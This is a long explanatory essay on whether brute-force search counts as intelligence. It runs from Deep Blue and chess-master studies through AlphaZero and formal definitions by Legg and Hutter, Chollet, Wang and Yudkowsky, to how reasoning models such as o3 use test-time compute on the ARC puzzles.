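After Deep Blue won a game in its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had given a more careful reason for denying that the machine was intelligent. In remarks that The Spokesman-Review printed, he said that computers were overtaking people in activities that we had thought required intelligence. "I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, because a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess, just as it is possible to fly without flapping wings.

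McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. In a New York Times article, he wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Afflictor's blog post *Saying That Deep Blue Doesn’t Really Think Is Like Saying An Airplane* takes its title from that article.

Both men accept that Deep Blue plays winning chess without using a person's method, much as a plane flies without flapping its wings. They disagree about whether "thinking" is a word like "flying", which covers any controlled travel through the air, or like "flapping", which names one way of moving. Deep Blue did think about chess if that means finding good moves by working out their consequences, but winning games doesn't show that it understood a position as a person does. The match could not settle which meaning of "thinking" is right, because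 both sides already agreed on the result.

Hofstadter, like the sceptic who corrects her belief about what chess requires, has a good reason to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. He has a weaker reason to say that chess involves no thought at all, because a machine might think only about one narrow subject.

Kasparov gave another reason in The New York Review of Books in 2010. He called Deep Blue's victory a human achievement by the IBM team and wrote that the machine "was only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent". Block similarly compared the conversation machine to a toaster and attributed the machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers.

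But Block's programmers had thought of every reply in advance, whereas Deep Blue's programmers had not thought of its moves and could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Shannon notes that the designer of a chess program could calculate any move it will make, and so in a sense can play equally well, but that the calculation would take her far too long. If she and the machine had the same time, the machine might well play better. Deep Blue's team deserves credit for the method and for much of the chess knowledge, but the individual moves depended on calculations that only the machine had done.

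Other critics appealed to qualities that have little to do with finding moves. One person quoted in The Spokesman-Review says that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asks whether the computer worries about its wife being bored by long games. In 1997 a New York Times editorial listed creativity, intuition, courage and the ability to be intimidated by Deep Blue among the things that might set people apart. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* makes fun of the last item and asks why anybody should find it nice to think that machines will never have such qualities. A machine that lacks them is unlike a person, but that doesn't settle whether it is intelligent about chess.

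### How much do chess masters search?

When people told McDermott that human grandmasters don't examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked them how they knew. They usually answered that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so. He replied that people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds.

The best-known evidence comes from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. Shannon reports that de Groot showed positions to chess masters and asked them to choose a move while describing their analysis aloud. In one experiment, the master considered 44 positions across 16 variations, which ranged from a single move by Black to nine moves, counting both players' moves. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, would examine 44 in about a fifth of a microsecond.

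Newell and Simon say that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. Masters can look as far ahead as many programs, but they consider very few moves at each turn. Shannon notes that a world champion could calculate some combinations 15 or 20 moves deep.

McDermott's question applies to this evidence because a master can describe only the thinking he is aware of. The figure of 44 positions doesn't include anything his brain did before a move occurred to him. To study that, we need experiments that don't rely on players' descriptions of their own thinking.

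In 1973, Herbert Simon and William Chase let players look at a chess position for a few seconds and then asked them to set it up again from memory. When the position came from a real game, a master could correctly place many more pieces than a beginner. This advantage largely disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random, so masters don't simply have better memories. They seem to recognise familiar groups of pieces, as a reader recognises words instead of separate letters.

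Newell and Simon estimate that a master needs something like 50,000 such patterns. Before them, Shannon thought that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and that noticing a resemblance to one of them guides his calculations towards lines more likely to succeed.

On this account, masters need little conscious search partly because they remember many patterns. This memory differs from a lookup table, which would need about 10^43 entries to cover chess and would be useless in any position it didn't contain. Masters can apply their patterns to positions they have never seen. The patterns usually suggest what to look at without settling which move to play, so masters still have to check whether the suggestion works.

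The experiments don't rule out a large unconscious search, but pattern recognition explains the results without one. McDermott tended to agree that grandmasters search differently from Deep Blue, but he thought their method would seem just as blind if a computer followed it. A program that compared each position with 50,000 stored patterns might impress us no more than one that examined 200 million positions a second. If so, it is unfair to admire people for using this method while dismissing a machine that does the same.

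### AlphaZero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that also uses learned judgement to limit its search. It started with the rules of chess and no examples of human play. For each position, its neural network, a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, gives every legal move a probability that reflects how promising the move seems. The network also estimates the result of the game as a value, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

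To choose a move, AlphaZero plays out many short lines in its search tree. At each step it favours moves that its neural network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it hasn't yet tried often. The last preference occasionally brings it back to moves it might have underestimated. After the search, it prefers the move it has tried most often. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, this method can't prove that the neglected moves are worse.

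The program learned by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure compared the network's estimates, v, with the result, z, and adjusted the network to reduce the error (z − v)^2. For an estimate of 0.4, the error was (−1 − 0.4)^2 = 1.96 if the player lost and 0.16 if the game was drawn. The procedure also brought the network's move probabilities closer to the moves the search had favored. The improved network made later searches better, and their results were used to improve the network further.

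Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, with one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

| Player | Positions examined per second |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 200,000,000 |
| Stockfish | 70,000,000 |
| AlphaZero | 80,000 |
| Kasparov | 2 |

Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero. The difference in computing work was smaller, since a neural network needs much more arithmetic to judge a position than a formula with hand-chosen features does. AlphaZero also ran on four specialised processors. But its results show that a program can discard moves by judgement and still beat one that searches far more widely. The earlier selective programs had failed at this, probably because their judgement was not good enough.

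Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search" and trace the idea to Shannon. Like a person, AlphaZero uses learned judgement to decide where to look, but it examines far more positions. In one minute it could examine 4.8 million, about 100,000 times as many as de Groot's master considered. By that count it is much closer to Stockfish than to a person.

The figures also leave out the work that AlphaZero did before the match. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the practice games and another 64 to train the networks. In chess, the program overtook Stockfish after four hours of this training. It could then search less in each game because it had already searched so much in practice. A lookup table is the extreme case, with every answer worked out in advance. Human masters also practise for years, so it would be unfair to count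 preparation against AlphaZero alone.

AlphaZero learned from practice to judge new positions, so what it gained was very different from a table. During training it also discovered on its own the 12 openings that people play most often. Shannon thought the chief weakness of his own program was that it could not learn from its mistakes. AlphaZero therefore fits Block's description of a machine with intelligence of its own better than Deep Blue does, since Deep Blue depended on people for its chess knowledge.

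With almost the same settings, the same method also produced a program that beat the computer champion at shogi (Japanese chess), and another that beat a version of DeepMind's earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, that had trained for only three days. But these wins don't show that any one program's learning was general, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. The copy that beat Stockfish at chess had learned nothing about playing Go.

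## What do AI researchers' definitions say about brute force?

DeepMind had to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and many AI researchers would more readily consider it less intelligent for that reason than for how much it searches. Researchers' definitions of intelligence mention breadth, learning, goals and the use of resources. The definitions differ on whether brute force counts as intelligence partly because they weight these criteria differently.

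In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which describe how people already use a word, from working definitions, which state how a researcher intends to use it and so give her research a goal. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Wang asks that a working definition be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. These requirements can conflict. A researcher whose definition makes a lookup table intelligent may know that most people would disagree, and accept this to keep the definition exact and simple.

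### Thinking or acting, humanly or rationally

In their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions by whether they concern thinking or acting, and by whether the standard is human performance or rationality. "Rational" here roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows.

| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The machine reasons as people do | The machine reasons correctly, for example by the rules of logic |
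| Acting | The machine behaves like a person, as in Turing's test | The machine pursues its goals as well as its information allows |

Definitions about acting judge a system by its behaviour, while definitions about thinking judge the process behind that behaviour. A chess machine that followed every line to its end would act rationally in chess, but it wouldn't think as a person does. It might still think rationally, since each step of minimax follows correctly from the rules of the game. Someone who objects that people don't think by brute force is therefore using only one of the four standards.

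Efficiency definitions compare a machine's success with the data, prior knowledge or computation used to achieve it. Neither of the two questions covers these resources.

The survey of definitions in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) includes all three types. Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" is behavioural. Dowe wanted a machine in Turing's test to have a compressed representation of its subject, which is a condition on process and rules out lookup tables. Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Some definitions mix the types. Poole and Mackworth say that only external behaviour defines intelligence, but their 1998 textbook with Goebel also mentions learning from experience and finite computation.

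### Universal intelligence, symbol by symbol

The best-known formal definition of intelligence is behavioural. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) compared psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Nearly all of these describe someone trying to achieve something in an environment that may surprise them. Legg and Hutter sum this up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

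To make this exact, they have an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Animal trainers use treats in much the same way, because they can't explain to a dog what they want. The agent's intelligence is then:

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),   summed over every μ in E
```

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, depending on everything that has happened so far.
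- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
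- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ tells us to add up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. Legg and Hutter regard preferring the simpler pattern as part of intelligence, so they give simple environments more weight, which rewards agents that prefer simpler patterns.

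As an invented example, suppose there were only two environments. The simple one takes 2 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/4, while the complex one takes 10 bits and has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that collects the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores 1/1,024. A generalist that collects half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 1/8, or 128 times as much.

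Deep Blue is such a specialist. It would do very well in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can't do anything else, so Legg and Hutter give it a very low score. They rank it below an agent that keeps a table of its observations and actions, with statistics on the rewards that followed. This agent repeats whatever has worked best so far nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. It would lose to any chess player, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

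The formula contains no term for how an agent chooses its actions or how long it takes, so searching 200 million positions a second is not why Deep Blue scores low. Two agents that would act alike after every possible history are the same π. A table could list what a very capable agent would do after every possible history of up to n turns. An environment's rewards never add up to more than 1, so the rewards after turn n, where the table ends, become negligible if n is large enough. A big enough table would therefore score as close to the original agent as we like.

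*Universal Intelligence* accepts this consequence. It replies to Block that an agent with a very high score works well in a huge range of situations, whether it uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers". Block's conversation machine would score poorly, though, because it can only hold typed conversations, which makes it as narrow as Deep Blue.

### AIXI, an agent that leaves nothing out

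Hutter also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he calls AIXI. It chooses each action in three steps:

1. It considers every environment in E, and weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far.
2. For each action it could take now, it considers every way in which events might continue, including its own later actions, and how likely each continuation is.
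3. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI's procedure resembles playing out a complete game tree without knowing which game one is playing. It weights environments by how likely they are, so it is not strictly brute-force search, but it never uses those weights to skip any possibilities. Newell and Simon thought that the task of intelligence is to prevent a combinatorial explosion, whereas AIXI, the most intelligent agent on Legg and Hutter's scale, works through every combination at every turn.

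Nobody can build AIXI. Being certain of an environment's complexity would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine which programs will eventually stop. Even with the complexities known, the calculation in the second step would be far too long to carry out. The score Υ is also uncomputable, because it depends on the same complexities. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, and that a test can approximate it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg (2011) began to investigate whether such an approximation could evaluate real agents.

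They suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that takes running time into account, since a short program that takes very long to run isn't particularly simple. This would make a test feasible, but the measure would count only the time needed to run the environment, so the agent could still take any amount of time.

A more damaging objection is that the weights depend on the reference machine used to measure complexity, in effect the programming language in which we write the descriptions. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this as one of two problems with the measure. If an environment's description is 20 bits longer in another language, its weight falls by a factor of about a million, so changing the language could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Legg and Hutter propose using only simple reference machines and expect little effect on highly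 capable agents, but they admit in *Universal Intelligence* that nobody has found an elegant solution.

The other problem raised in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* is that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex. Legg and Hutter intend simple environments to dominate, because otherwise their measure wouldn't reward agents for using Occam's razor. They also distinguish complexity from difficulty, since a complex environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

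### Should the definition mention resources?

*Universal Intelligence* says that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If nothing can escape such limits, the definition needn't mention them. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The paper adds that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

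The rat example is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size. The claim that resource limits are superfluous is weaker, because the formula leaves out the time limits that real agents face. The environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so an agent that thinks for a billion years before each action loses nothing, though it would run out of time on a real chess clock or be caught by a real predator. Resource limits would be superfluous only if the environments in the definition kept changing while the agent was thinking, as real ones do.

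Wang objects that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit. He also argues that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by evaluating every possibility, which is basically what AIXI does.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Universal Intelligence* describes finding algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI. It calls this "efficiency of intelligence" and keeps the word "intelligence" for the ability itself. On this view, alpha-beta pruning would make a game-playing program more efficient, but it would make the program more intelligent only if it led to better play.

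### Learning a lot from a little

The AI researcher François Chollet puts efficiency into the definition itself, though it is an efficiency of learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice data. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. In words, his formula for one task is:

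```
skill × generalisation difficulty
---------------------------------
      priors + experience
```

He multiplies this by the value we place on the task, averages the result over the courses of training the system might receive, and then averages over all the tasks.

He measures each part as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs well enough at the task. *Priors* are the fraction of that program's information that the system has before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction still missing when the original system is combined with the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It is zero if that program also works for whatever comes later.

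Suppose the shortest good program is 1,000 bits long and two learners reach the same skill. Each starts with 100 relevant bits, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first learner needs 300 bits of experience, so its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second needs 700 bits, so its score is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75. By this measure, the first learner is twice as intelligent on this task. A machine that started with all the answers would have priors of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0, so it would score 0 however well it performed.

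Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the program it produces. A finished chess program has skill, but on his account only what produced it can have intelligence, whether that was a training procedure like AlphaZero's or a programmer.

Chollet's definition doesn't rule out storing examples. In one of his examples, a learner has to label points on a line and sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is "true". A program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet argues from this that the simplest summary of past data may discard information needed for future cases. Storing examples is useful here because the program can use them to label new points, which a plain lookup table can't do.

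The formula includes prior knowledge and experience but leaves out computation. Chollet acknowledges this and lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add. He considers efficient use of information the most useful kind for advancing AI research. So if a machine is given three examples of a new kind of puzzle, tries a trillion possible rules and finds one that works on new cases, the number of attempts doesn't lower its score.

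Because the formula doesn't count computation, it has the strange consequence that perfect chess requires hardly any learning. The shortest program for perfect play is probably a few lines that state the rules and then play out every possible game, so a system that starts with the rules would have most of the information it needs. Shannon's estimate shows that nobody could ever run that program. Most of what separates a beginner who knows the rules from a perfect player is computation.

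Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 example pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the test-taker has to produce the output for a new input grid. The test-taker gets three attempts, which is far too few for guessing, since even a 3 × 3 grid with ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. But a machine could search through many possible rules and check them against the examples before it answers. Chollet's conditions for a good test limit built-in knowledge and practice data, but not this kind of search.

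In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. The lay surveys support this doubt. In Coane and colleagues' study, knowledge was the most common theme in people's definitions of being intelligent, but Chollet counts what a system already knows against it. He can reply that he never claimed to have the one true definition, only one that helps researchers build and test flexible machines. This is a good defence of a working definition, but it means a low score on his measure doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent in the everyday sense.

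Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks to include. Legg and Hutter want a single absolute scale that doesn't favour any species. Chollet rejects this and argues that any measure needs a definite range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only sensible choice at present. Neither choice directly affects whether brute force counts as intelligence, but a machine could do well on one scale and badly on the other.

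### Coping without enough knowledge or time

Wang's own definition excludes brute force most clearly. He considers a system intelligent if it can adjust to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient, in his sense, when the system doesn't know a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are insufficient when it can't carry out such a procedure, usually for lack of time.

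The system must also be finite, work in real time, and be open. Being finite means that its speed and memory are roughly constant. Working in real time means that new tasks can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value as it gets later. Being open means that it has to deal reasonably with tasks and information that nobody prepared it for.

A complete lookup table has sufficient knowledge, and a machine that can try every possibility has sufficient resources, so neither shows intelligence in Wang's sense. He contrasts intelligence with "a constant and invariant ability", such as instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines. He says that a fixed method is usually simpler and more efficient than an intelligent one if the environment hardly changes. By this reasoning, playing noughts and crosses on a modern computer doesn't require intelligence, and exhaustive search is a good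 way to do it.

Wang doesn't think selective search is enough for intelligence either. He notes that Newell and Simon's programs used heuristics instead of exhaustive search, but didn't learn or revise those heuristics and didn't work in real time. He would presumably deny on the same grounds that AlphaZero shows intelligence during a match if its network no longer changes, even if he thought it showed intelligence during training.

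According to Wang, the shortage of knowledge and resources exists when a system starts on a problem, even if the system goes on to solve it, and the definition concerns how the system works in general. This is Wang's answer to the objection that a system that solves a problem must have had enough of both. A student who works out an unfamiliar proof in an exam, for example, didn't know the procedure when she opened the paper.

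Legg and Hutter's objection is harder to answer. Suppose engineers give an adaptive machine enough computing power to examine every possibility in every problem it meets. It now solves everything it solved before, and more, but its resources are no longer insufficient, as Wang's definition requires. Wang could reply that no finite machine in a truly open environment will ever have that much power, because new problems will always exceed its resources. That reply protects the definition in practice, but it doesn't explain why more power should make the imagined machine less intelligent.

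Wang judges adaptation by what the system attempts and by its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the attempt makes things worse. *Universal Intelligence* makes a similar point with a game. Somebody lays out twenty $10 notes and asks the player about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Saying yes has always earned the player the money, so yes is the intelligent answer in round 13, even though the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive by luck. The 19 viewers who rated a mouse by its strategy, whether or not it was lucky, judged intelligence in a similar way.

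Stuart Russell proposed a related idea, bounded optimality, which Wang describes as the capacity to behave as successfully as possible with the information and computation available. This standard can be more favorable to brute force. If a problem is small and the computer is fast, an exhaustive program may be the best one the computer could run, and it would then count as fully rational.

### Counting bits of optimisation

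Another approach measures how hard it would be to get a result by chance. *Optimization*, a 2008 blog post by the AI safety writer Yudkowsky, discusses processes that steer the world towards outcomes they rank highly. *Measuring Optimization Power*, from the same series, explains how to quantify this steering. We count the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then divide by the total number of possible outcomes. A smaller fraction means the result would be harder to get by chance. To express the measure in bits, we invert the fraction and take its base-2 logarithm, so achieving the single best outcome out of 1,024 takes 10 bits.

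Opening a padlock with 10,000 possible codes, only one of which works, takes log2(10,000), or about 13.3, bits of optimisation power. An owner who guesses birthdays and one who counts up from 0000 both end up with an open lock, so they exert the same optimisation power. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky therefore proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used. If the birthday guesser succeeds on her 20th attempt, she achieves about 0.66 bits per attempt. Counting takes 5,000 attempts on average, which works out to about 0.0027 bits per attempt, or 250 times less.

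Brute force does even worse on longer problems. With eight dials, the target is worth 26.6 bits, twice as many as before, but counting takes 50 million attempts on average, so bits per attempt fall by a factor of 5,000. This measure, unlike Legg and Hutter's, therefore reflects the combinatorial explosion.

Whether a lookup table is efficient depends on which resources we count. A system can use little of one resource, such as attempts, time, energy or data, and a lot of another. A locksmith who finds the code in his register gets 13.3 bits from a single lookup, far more than the birthday guesser gets per attempt. But if we include the work of compiling the register, or the space it takes up, his efficiency may be very low. Counting AlphaZero's practice games would change its figure in the same way.

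The number of bits also depends on what we assume would happen otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of several proposals, makes this explicit by including a default distribution, meaning the outcomes to expect if nobody acts or if somebody takes a standard action. If half of all padlocks are already open when their owners pick them up, getting an open lock counts as only 1 bit. A defender can reply that comparisons still make sense as long as we use the same default and the same resources for everyone. That works for two people with the same padlock, but it is much harder to find a common default and equal resources for a chess program and a physicist.

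### What researchers choose from a list

Formal definitions come from a few people who have thought hard about the word. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, by Bertram Højer and colleagues, gives some idea of what other researchers think. 303 researchers in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience completed its survey between November 2024 and January 2025. Højer's team drew up ten criteria, mainly from a collection of more than 70 definitions, and asked respondents which ones mattered for their use of "intelligence".

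| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in the language models of that time |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |

The other items on the list were perception, interaction with an environment and having a body. The survey described generalisation as successfully handling new types of data and situations, and problem solving as solving specific problems in a familiar domain. Deep Blue could solve problems in this sense but could not generalise. The respondents therefore favoured breadth, as Legg and Hutter do, and their answers fit Chollet's and Wang's emphasis on novelty.

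The survey answers don't show what researchers think of brute force, because none of the ten criteria concerns the amount of computation a system uses. A respondent who ticked generalisation might or might not call a machine intelligent if it generalised by trying a trillion rules. The respondents were also self-selected, mostly academics in Europe and North America, and many people dropped out when they reached the questions about intelligence.

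Only 29% of respondents agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent. About 56% of students agreed, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. The models ranked below ants and above amoebas in the share of respondents who called them intelligent. When asked about future systems based on similar technology, about 40% of respondents agreed that they would be intelligent. Language models have changed a great deal since January 2025, so these figures don't show how researchers judge present systems.

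### The verdicts compared

Wang offers no data for his claim about what people think of exhaustive search, or for his claim that many people associate intelligence with being creative, autonomous and flexible. Sternberg's lists clearly support only one of these three qualities, flexibility. The table's last row, on the everyday concept, is therefore much less certain than the others.

| Definition | Complete lookup table | Exhaustive search | Selective search | Fast learner |
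|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | High if it covers many environments, very low if it covers one | The same as for any method with the same results | No extra credit for the work saved | High if it learns in many environments |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Zero, or close to it, if the answers were built in | No penalty for computation, but little credit if programmers built in the skill | No extra credit for the work saved | High if it needs little knowledge and data |
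| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | Not intelligent | Not intelligent | Intelligent only if it revises its methods from experience | Intelligent if it keeps learning as it works |
| Optimisation power (Yudkowsky), before dividing by resources | Depends only on the result | Depends only on the result | Depends only on the result | Depends only on the result |
| Optimisation power divided by resources | High per lookup, possibly very low if we count making and storing the table | Low, and lower for longer problems | Higher than exhaustive search for the same result | High if we count data as a resource |
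| Block's process condition | Not intelligent | Unclear, since he doesn't define rich processing | Unclear for the same reason | More promising, since he mentions general learning |
| Everyday concept | Not tested directly; people value knowledge, especially when someone applies it | Not tested in pure form; a mouse that had to look everywhere scored 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 | Probably favourable; viewers rated a sensible search order highly | Probably favourable; the ideal intelligent person learns from experience |

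## Do today's AI systems solve problems by brute force?

To apply most of these definitions to a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, we need to know how it produces its answers. Its core is a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the numbers in the network until its predictions are good. After that, the numbers normally stay fixed, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, picking each one at random according to the probabilities the network calculates.

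Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released an early example, o1-preview, in September 2024. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs competitions on Chollet's ARC puzzles, infers in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that OpenAI rewarded the model partly for reasoning that led to correct answers in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

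Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model uses to solve a problem it is given. A system can use it for longer reasoning, in which the model may notice a mistake and start again, or to generate many separate answers to the same question. A procedure called a verifier can then check whether the answers are correct and pick one. The extra time can improve results. On 400 ARC puzzles, o1-preview took 70 hours and solved 21%, while an older model, GPT-4o, took half an hour and solved 9%.

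### Many tries and a way to check them

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails 500 times in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A system that runs the model 500 times and uses a perfect verifier to pick out a correct answer would therefore solve the problem about 99.3% of the time, even though each try still has a 99% chance of failing.

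Without a verifier, the system has about five correct answers mixed in with 495 wrong ones, and picking one at random brings its accuracy back to 1%. Choosing the most common answer instead helps if the wrong answers are all different, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake. A slightly unreliable verifier is also much worse than a perfect one. If it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, it will pass about five of each, and the system will be right only about half the time.

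Repeated tries also help little when the chance of success per try is close to zero. If that chance is one in a million, 500 tries produce a correct answer about 0.05% of the time, and reaching 99.3% again takes about five million tries. Over those five million tries, the unreliable verifier would have accepted about 50,000 wrong answers and about five correct ones.

A model's average score on a test is not necessarily its chance of solving each problem in one try. A model that scores 1% might have a 1% chance on every problem, or it might always solve one problem in a hundred and never solve the rest. In the second case, its score would still be 1% after 500 tries at each problem.

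Sampling many candidate programs from a language model is selective search, unlike trying every code on a padlock. Suppose the answer is a computer program 200 characters long, with about 100 possible symbols in each place. There are 100^200 = 10^400 such strings, and hardly any of them would run. A language model trained on a lot of code usually writes something that runs and has some connection with the problem, because training has concentrated the probability on a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

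Sampling many answers from a language model can still be a wasteful kind of selective search. Independent samples may repeat one another, and the model can't use its failed attempts unless the system includes them in its input, much like a padlock owner who guesses birthdays but forgets which ones she has tried. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on solving ARC puzzles with short programs, goes further and suggests that generating huge numbers of candidates with a language model can be seen as a form of brute-force search.

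That is the looser sense of "brute force", meaning a lot of computation. But the complaint is about more than wording. If a model's guesses were only slightly better than blind ones, the number of guesses would explain most of its success. So we need to know how many candidates a system tries, and how well a search without the model's knowledge would have done.

### Searching for programs

The ARC puzzles are a useful example because people have tried both kinds of search on them. Each puzzle illustrates a rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. A machine can search for a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. Checking a program against the pairs takes little compute, but the check is imperfect because a program can fit every pair and still get the new grid wrong.

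A programmer known as Icecuber won the first public competition, in 2020, with a search of this kind. According to *ConceptSearch* (2024), he wrote 142 functions that each change a grid. If we treat a program as a simple chain of these functions, there are 142 chains of length one, 20,164 of length two, about 2.9 million of length three and over 400 million of length four. The search can therefore solve only puzzles whose rule can be written as a short chain of these functions. Icecuber also narrowed the search by choosing functions that seemed likely to matter.

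His entry solved 20% of the private test puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that that year's entries together solved 49%, while no entry based on deep learning scored above 1%. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, scored 0% on the public puzzles. Brute force did best at first on a test that Chollet had designed to reward efficient learning.

In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle. His system ran the programs on the examples and had the model repair the most promising failures. It scored 43%, while GPT-4o answering directly scored 5%. ARC Prize notes that Greenblatt found accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Chollet and colleagues estimate that a system like his would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which works out to about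 2.7 percentage points per doubling.

Blind search can produce a similar curve, so we can't identify the kind of search from steady gains with more computation. Another competitor reached 40% that year by brute-force search over hand-written functions, and Chollet and colleagues judged that the two methods had comparable computing budgets. GPT-4o's knowledge of programming meant that nobody had to write such functions for these puzzles, but it had not yet made the search much more successful.

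OpenAI's o3 changed this in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives two results on the same 100 puzzles:

| Answers sampled per puzzle | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The costs depend on which price list is used. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) puts them at $200 and $20,000. Whatever the price, the last 12 points took about 170 times as many samples, and they do look like brute computation. The first 75.7% is harder to explain that way, since Greenblatt's system needed 2,048 programs to reach 43%.

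But an o3 sample was much longer than a short program. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens, or about 56,000 per sample, which is enough for a search within the reasoning itself. ARC Prize speculated that o3 searched among possible chains of reasoning, using another model to evaluate which were promising, much as AlphaZero searches among moves. It was more confident that the result was not just brute force, because no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to the same score. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and that training may explain part of its success.

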